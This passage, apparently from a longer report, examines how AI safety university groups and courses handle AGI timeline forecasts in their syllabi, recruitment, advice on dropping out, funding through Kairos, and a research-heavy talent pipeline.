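The same page had a single quotation, which had been there since at least June, from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic: "AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027." By early December BlueDot Impact had added quotations from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Both are about taking the risks seriously, and neither gives a year. The AGI Strategy page also quotes Amodei and von der Leyen, along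 with Sundar Pichai of Google and David Sacks, whom it identifies as the White House's AI adviser, and again only Amodei gives a date.

He knows more than almost anyone about what unreleased models can do, but he also runs a company that profits when people believe AI will soon be enormously powerful. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a milestone close to his, and the median expert's date was more than 20 years later than his. Someone who sees the advertisement but never takes the course won't learn about such forecasts.

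Advertising can also affect who applies. BlueDot Impact describes its ideal applicant as someone who has read some essays, watched the talks, and thinks the people building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well. A cohort of eight such people may contain nobody who doubts the predicted dates for AGI. BlueDot openly calls the course a "launchpad" for a career in AI safety, so its purpose is clear to participants. In the intensive version, they go from the first reading to a personal plan in five days, the same length as the retreat where Banerjee adopted the views he later regretted. But they have about three hours a day for reading and writing, enough to include Erdil's essay if a facilitator suggests it.

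## Student groups and short timelines, 2024 to 2026

BlueDot's AGI Strategy course has a whole unit on how fast AI is improving, but many student groups took their syllabi from BlueDot's alignment course or from one another. The five syllabi below present the pace of progress mostly as a set of trends, usually in the first week.

| Group | Course | Where the pace of progress comes in | Date or trends |
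|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Technical, autumn 2024 | First session, shared with an introduction to AI safety | Trends |
| Harvard | Policy, summer 2025 | Two of four readings in week 1 | Trends, with a projection of computing to 2030 |
| Berkeley | Policy, autumn 2025 | Two of four readings in week 1 | Trends |
| Toronto | Technical, autumn 2025 | No week of its own | Neither, in the week titles |
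| MIT | Technical, spring 2026 | Week 1 | Trends, extended towards AGI |

Harvard's syllabus comes closest to giving a date. The draft for the summer (AISST, 2025) assigned about 45 minutes of reading and video for week 1, including 28 minutes on the pace of progress. Eight of those were for a 2023 article called "4 charts that show why AI progress is unlikely to slow down". The other 20 were for parts of "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a report by Sevilla and colleagues on whether developers will have enough chips and data to keep training larger models. Knowing that they will would not tell a student when AGI will arrive, because that also depends on how much computation AGI needs.

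Berkeley's group, BASIS, adapted Harvard's syllabus and assigned the same article. The group's other reading on progress was Ngo's illustrated history of deep learning, so students got the case for continued progress without a long discussion of what could stop it. Both texts date from 2023, so they were rather old for an autumn 2025 course on current trends.

The Brown AI Safety Team assigned about an hour of reading to cover both current trends and why AI safety matters. In Toronto, TAISI described its curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment course. TAISI's eight weeks began with language models and ended with contributing to AI safety, but none was about timelines. BlueDot's own course had no week on timelines in 2024 either.

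MIT AI Alignment's *Week 1* is meant to teach fellows the "major arguments for acceleration vs. slowdown". The rest of the week is about how fast AI will improve, including the possibility of sudden jumps, so the phrase probably refers to the pace of progress, though it could also refer to whether society should speed AI up or slow it down. The further readings include a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single AI project could race far ahead of everyone else.

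Alexander's essay on biological anchors is also only further reading. BlueDot had made it a main reading in 2023, but by 2026 Alexander himself had shown how far off one of Cotra's inputs was, so moving the essay down the list was reasonable. However, MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, so fellows who do only what the course requires may never open the further readings. The meetings could easily include two opposing texts, such as *AI 2027* and Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines, which 80,000 Hours listed together in 2025.

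Trends are also easy to get wrong. After a week on Epoch AI's figures, a member of the student reading group CAIAC (2025) wrote that training costs were growing 3,000-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million one year would cost $300 billion the next. Costs actually grow a few-fold a year, and a facilitator would have caught the mistake by asking the group to calculate the next year's cost.

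### How organisers planned for AGI soon

Organisers were often more explicit about timelines in their own plans than in their syllabi. In the 2024–25 academic year, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative received more than 160 applications for its introductory fellowship and ran 16 groups of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv then announced in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that the group would put less effort into training new people and more into finding safety work for people who already had the skills, a change they said was "partially due to timelines".

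The group estimated that a good first-year student would need at least two years to learn enough for a technical job in industry, whereas most graduate students only had to redirect their research. It also expected undergraduates to learn the skills they needed elsewhere. It therefore planned to advertise less to undergraduates, connect professors with grants, and run workshops for university leaders. It had already run a role-play about AGI with staff, and senior professors came even though they found its premises "ridiculous".

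The same post advises other groups to recruit first-year students, because many haven't chosen a career and those who stay can help run the group for several years. The second reason is weak if AGI is three years away, though someone who is unsure about timelines can sensibly prepare for both short and long ones.

An organiser from the University of Chicago disagreed with the new emphasis. The Chicago group gives beginners their first research experience, which the organiser thought could help them get a job in AI safety about a year sooner. Getting that job would still probably take three years or more, too long for the *AI 2027* scenario. The organiser considered the work worthwhile anyway, because student groups can achieve much more if there are at least five years left.

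The organiser also admitted thinking short timelines were much less likely than most other organisers did, and suspected that this was why they kept finding arguments for planning around longer ones. That is a good reason to check the argument, but it may still be right. A group should consider both how likely short and long timelines are and how much it could accomplish under each.

Georgia Tech's organisers replied that they wanted to reserve research places for the best people. One added that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who volunteered for research there had no previous exposure to research. The organiser said a first published paper on AI safety would help the rest more.

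### Three, ten or 25 years

Rough numbers make the disagreement easier to assess. Suppose a first-year student needs three years to reach a safety job, a graduate student needs six months, and only work done before AGI counts.

| AGI arrives in | Years of work from a first-year student | Years of work from a graduate student | What a group should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 2.5 | Help for graduate students, professors and other skilled people to switch to safety work now |
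| 10 years | 7 | 9.5 | First research projects and technical training for beginners |
| 25 years | 22 | 24.5 | Preparation for doctorates and academic careers, and records that help later organisers |

The graduate student has a 2.5-year lead regardless of when AGI arrives. That lead determines whether someone is useful if AGI is three years away, but it is only about a tenth of the remaining time if AGI is 25 years away.

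However, first-years may be easier to recruit. If a group can bring three of them into the field with the same effort as one graduate student, they provide 21 years of work in the ten-year case, and the graduate student provides 9.5. A group that considers only the three-year and ten-year cases should then favour first-years unless it is more than 82% sure of the three-year case. If each year of work is worth five times as much in the three-year case, because few people will have had time to contribute, the threshold falls to 48%. The choice therefore depends as much on the value of early work, which nobody has measured, as on the forecast.

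An introductory course is worth running in all three cases, provided it is also open to graduate students and staff. It takes little time and finds people who already have useful skills. Yixiong and Parv estimated that over 90% of their organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship, although fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged. Career conversations and work with professors are also worthwhile in all three cases, since both can help someone switch within months and still matter decades later. At Georgia Tech, about a dozen people wrote a response to a government consultation in about three weeks.

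Long technical training for beginners is the hardest to justify if AGI is close. It also worked badly at Georgia Tech, for reasons unrelated to timelines. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of the about 40 people who joined the group's rapid training cohorts still work with the group. The organisers concluded that a demanding curriculum needs more supervision than they could give, and replaced the cohorts with workshops of two to three hours.

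The group favoured graduate students for its technical fellowship that autumn, accepting half of the graduate applicants and 27% of the undergraduates. In the spring, when fewer people applied, it accepted 80% of graduate students and 76% of undergraduates. So the preference mattered mainly when places were scarce, and it may have reflected applicants' qualifications more than the organisers' timelines.

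More than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time roles in AI safety. The organisers call the year an outlier, and note that almost everyone in the group who had completed a competitive fellowship was interested in AI safety early on. Some of them might have succeeded without the group.

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative found that many fellows stopped attending or doing the readings. Its technical groups ended at about half their starting size, while its policy groups kept 85% of their members. The organisers are considering having participants read during meetings again. They are also shifting the curriculum away from technical papers and towards strategy and motivating AI safety. This leaves more room to discuss timelines, but a course meant to motivate people is more likely to leave out objections.

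### Whether to finish a degree

In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate describes starting university with a median estimate of 20 years to AGI. The estimate had fallen to three by the final year and later rose to five. The graduate avoided most time-consuming courses and designed a major with few requirements, which freed hundreds of hours for AI safety.

The graduate argues that a hard course uses up whole percentage points of a short career. This is about right, since 15 hours a week for 13 weeks is 195 hours, or 2% of a five-year career at 2,000 hours a year, compared with 0.2% of a 40-year one. But the calculation omits the value of what the course teaches. The graduate now regrets skipping more advanced statistics, which proved useful at work. A commenter added that spending half one's time on obscure theory could be the better choice even with little time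 left, if a few exceptional results matter far more than steady output.

When friends asked whether to drop out, the graduate replied, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate thought that someone with a full-time safety role should take it, but that someone who would only study alone and look for work should hesitate. University is a good place to wait because students can keep applying for jobs without leaving a gap in their CV. This advice is sound on almost any timeline, since a student who leaves without a role mostly swaps coursework for job applications. But waiting is expensive for a student who pays full tuition, and a leave of absence may be a cheaper way to keep the option of returning.

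Other students publicly asked for advice. In February 2025, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 wrote in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?* that they were thinking seriously about dropping out or changing majors. One prediction market gave a slightly less than even chance (48%) of AGI before 2028, and the median estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2030.

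One respondent strongly discouraged almost anyone who wanted a high-impact career from leaving without an excellent alternative. Another objected that the Metaculus question didn't require AI to match people at everything, so the forecast date was less relevant to the student's career than it seemed.

In 2026 a Georgia Tech student who had finished one year published *Arguments for and against me dropping out*. The student put their engagement with coursework at about 65% in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expected it to fall to around 15%. They argued that they were therefore choosing between leaving and barely studying. But the expected low engagement was partly their own choice. A reader suggested an easier major that might take 15 hours a week and would still lead to a degree in case timelines turned out to be longer.

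The student listed short timelines among the strongest reasons to leave, but called their belief in them "pretty unprincipled" and wanted to think about it much more before deciding. They had no definite plan for what to do instead, and worried that they hadn't yet learned enough to contribute in the long run. They gave themselves until the end of the year to decide.

Forecasts can change more than once during a degree. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, someone who had led workshops on planning for early AGI gave a median of three years. They later lengthened their timeline, then on 17 November 2026 returned their median to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

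An older post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, recommends paying more attention to whether a doctorate suits the person than to anyone's median forecast for AGI. That is harder to accept if AGI is three years away, because most doctorates take longer. But if the median is ten years or more away, the difference between a good and a bad fit could easily matter more than a change of a few years in the forecast.

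### Students in the press

In 2025 Forbes interviewed students and graduates who expected AGI soon. Landymore retold some of the interviews for Futurism in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. Alice Blair, who had entered MIT in 2023, said she worried that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". She dropped out, became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to return. She was already interested in AI safety when she entered MIT, where she had hoped to meet people who wanted to make AI safe.

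Nikola Jurković, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety group, told Forbes that if AI will automate a student's career by the end of the decade, each year at university is a year lost. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called AGI within five years "extremely unlikely", because problems such as made-up facts and reasoning errors remained.

These reports are about individuals, and such departures still seem uncommon. The Harvard graduate counted about ten students in the Boston area who, over three years, had left or taken leave because of AGI, in a community where more than 100 were considering work on AI safety. The Chicago organiser knew of three at that university. Nobody has published a comparison of how students who left and similar students who stayed have fared.

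### Who supports the groups

AI safety groups now have their own support organisation, Kairos. In his December 2023 plan for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Covarrubias wanted the project supporting these groups to have a public identity separate from effective altruism, partly to reach people outside it. *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, October 2024) announced that the new organisation would run the project's mentoring programme for organisers and a programme that pairs beginners with research mentors.

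*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes how Kairos would support student groups once it took over their funding. Open Philanthropy had wanted to move its smaller grant programmes elsewhere, but said it still considered the groups' work "extremely impactful".

Kairos gives each group an initial $500, then agrees a longer-term budget with the organisers and their mentors. Organisers without a legal entity pay expenses with a capped card instead of receiving money in their own bank accounts. Selected graduate students may receive a stipend for their time, but the announcement includes none for undergraduates. That removes much of the incentive that worried critics in 2022 and 2023, when undergraduates could earn substantial sums for organising. Funding for the groups themselves stayed at about the same level.

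Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which tries to persuade capable students to start groups and offers to do some of the early organising. It acknowledges that founders must trust their own knowledge enough to lead, usually alone. The initiative could bring groups to universities that would otherwise have none, but it could also put a student who has only just learned the arguments in charge of teaching them.

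Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center* has articles for organisers and a list of opportunities, roughly in order from reading about AI safety to a course, an internship and a full-time job. That order is useful for people who have already decided on the field, but organisers have to make clear to everyone else that stopping after the course is a perfectly good outcome.

Some of the advice on honesty comes from the groups themselves. Organisers at the University of British Columbia started with a broad definition of AI safety, and in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* they advise others to communicate precisely. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about the field, but more than 50 people joined their programmes in the first year. They thought the effect on careers was "significant but not huge", but had little evidence either way.

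Georgia Tech's organisers recommend frequent one-to-one conversations because they think people rarely change careers just from reading blogs and attending talks. They also advise telling promising members that they would make good organisers, since raising someone's ambitions is "often a self-fulfilling prophecy". These methods resemble the ones that put some students off in 2022. Conversations are much less likely to put pressure on students if the organiser is willing to tell them to stay in their course, as the Harvard graduate sometimes did.

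### A pipeline built for researchers

Much of the newer criticism is about where recruits end up. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) describes spending six months applying unsuccessfully for fellowships after attending a selective programme for school students. He later counted more than 20 full-time training fellowships in AI safety, but knew of only three for people who didn't want to do research. Yet in a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit.

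Clay argues that this also affects who gets other jobs. Research fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, and their graduates can easily show employers that they care about the mission. Some go on to manage organisations or work in policy, although the fellowships chose them for their research ability. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a fellowship takes the 50 best researchers. If research and advocacy ability were unrelated, each of the ten best advocates would have only a 5% chance of getting in.

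Technical and management abilities are probably related, which was the main reply in the comments on *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*. Clay had compared a researcher who became a manager with an experienced manager who came to AI safety later. One commenter who had done a lot of hiring would choose the researcher, because they could teach a researcher to manage adequately but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, having taught maths to non-technical people at an EA organisation, all of whom eventually dropped out.

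These replies are persuasive about managing technical teams, but much less persuasive about talking to journalists or organising a campaign. The hirer also doubted that employers overlook people who care about the mission, but conceded that a well-known research fellowship has an advantage because employers know what doing well in it looks like. The hirer had taken on four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's examples, and might have missed two or three of them if the person reading their CVs hadn't realised what made them stand out.

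Other readers explained that employers are reluctant to train beginners in operations because bad operations work can harm a whole organisation, while bad research usually wastes only a mentor's time. One training programme had already started a governance version for people who didn't want to be researchers. Nine months later, another reader pointed to a new residency and a field-building track at MATS, though it was too early to see results.

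Short timelines strengthen Clay's case if beginners can become useful in policy or advocacy sooner than in research. Student groups are also well placed to help. Interest was high at Georgia Tech, where the policy fellowship received 94 applications in autumn 2025 and accepted about 22.

Selection can also make a field too uniform. Transformer's article on insularity describes a small community whose members fund, train, hire and befriend one another, which makes it easy to mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Researchers in the article defend the arrangement as faster. One says it is much easier to work with people he already knows than to vet strangers, and another says that waiting three months for a conference is far too long at the frontier of AI. But this preference for familiar people puts students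 from groups with no connections to the field at a disadvantage.

Even trained people may struggle to find work. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* blamed a failure to match candidates with roles, not the candidates themselves. It is hard to know how common this is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds little information on how many people from technical research fellowships build careers in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. But MATS is unusually prestigious, and its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, so a first-year student deciding whether to leave university can't treat 80% as their own chance of finding a job.
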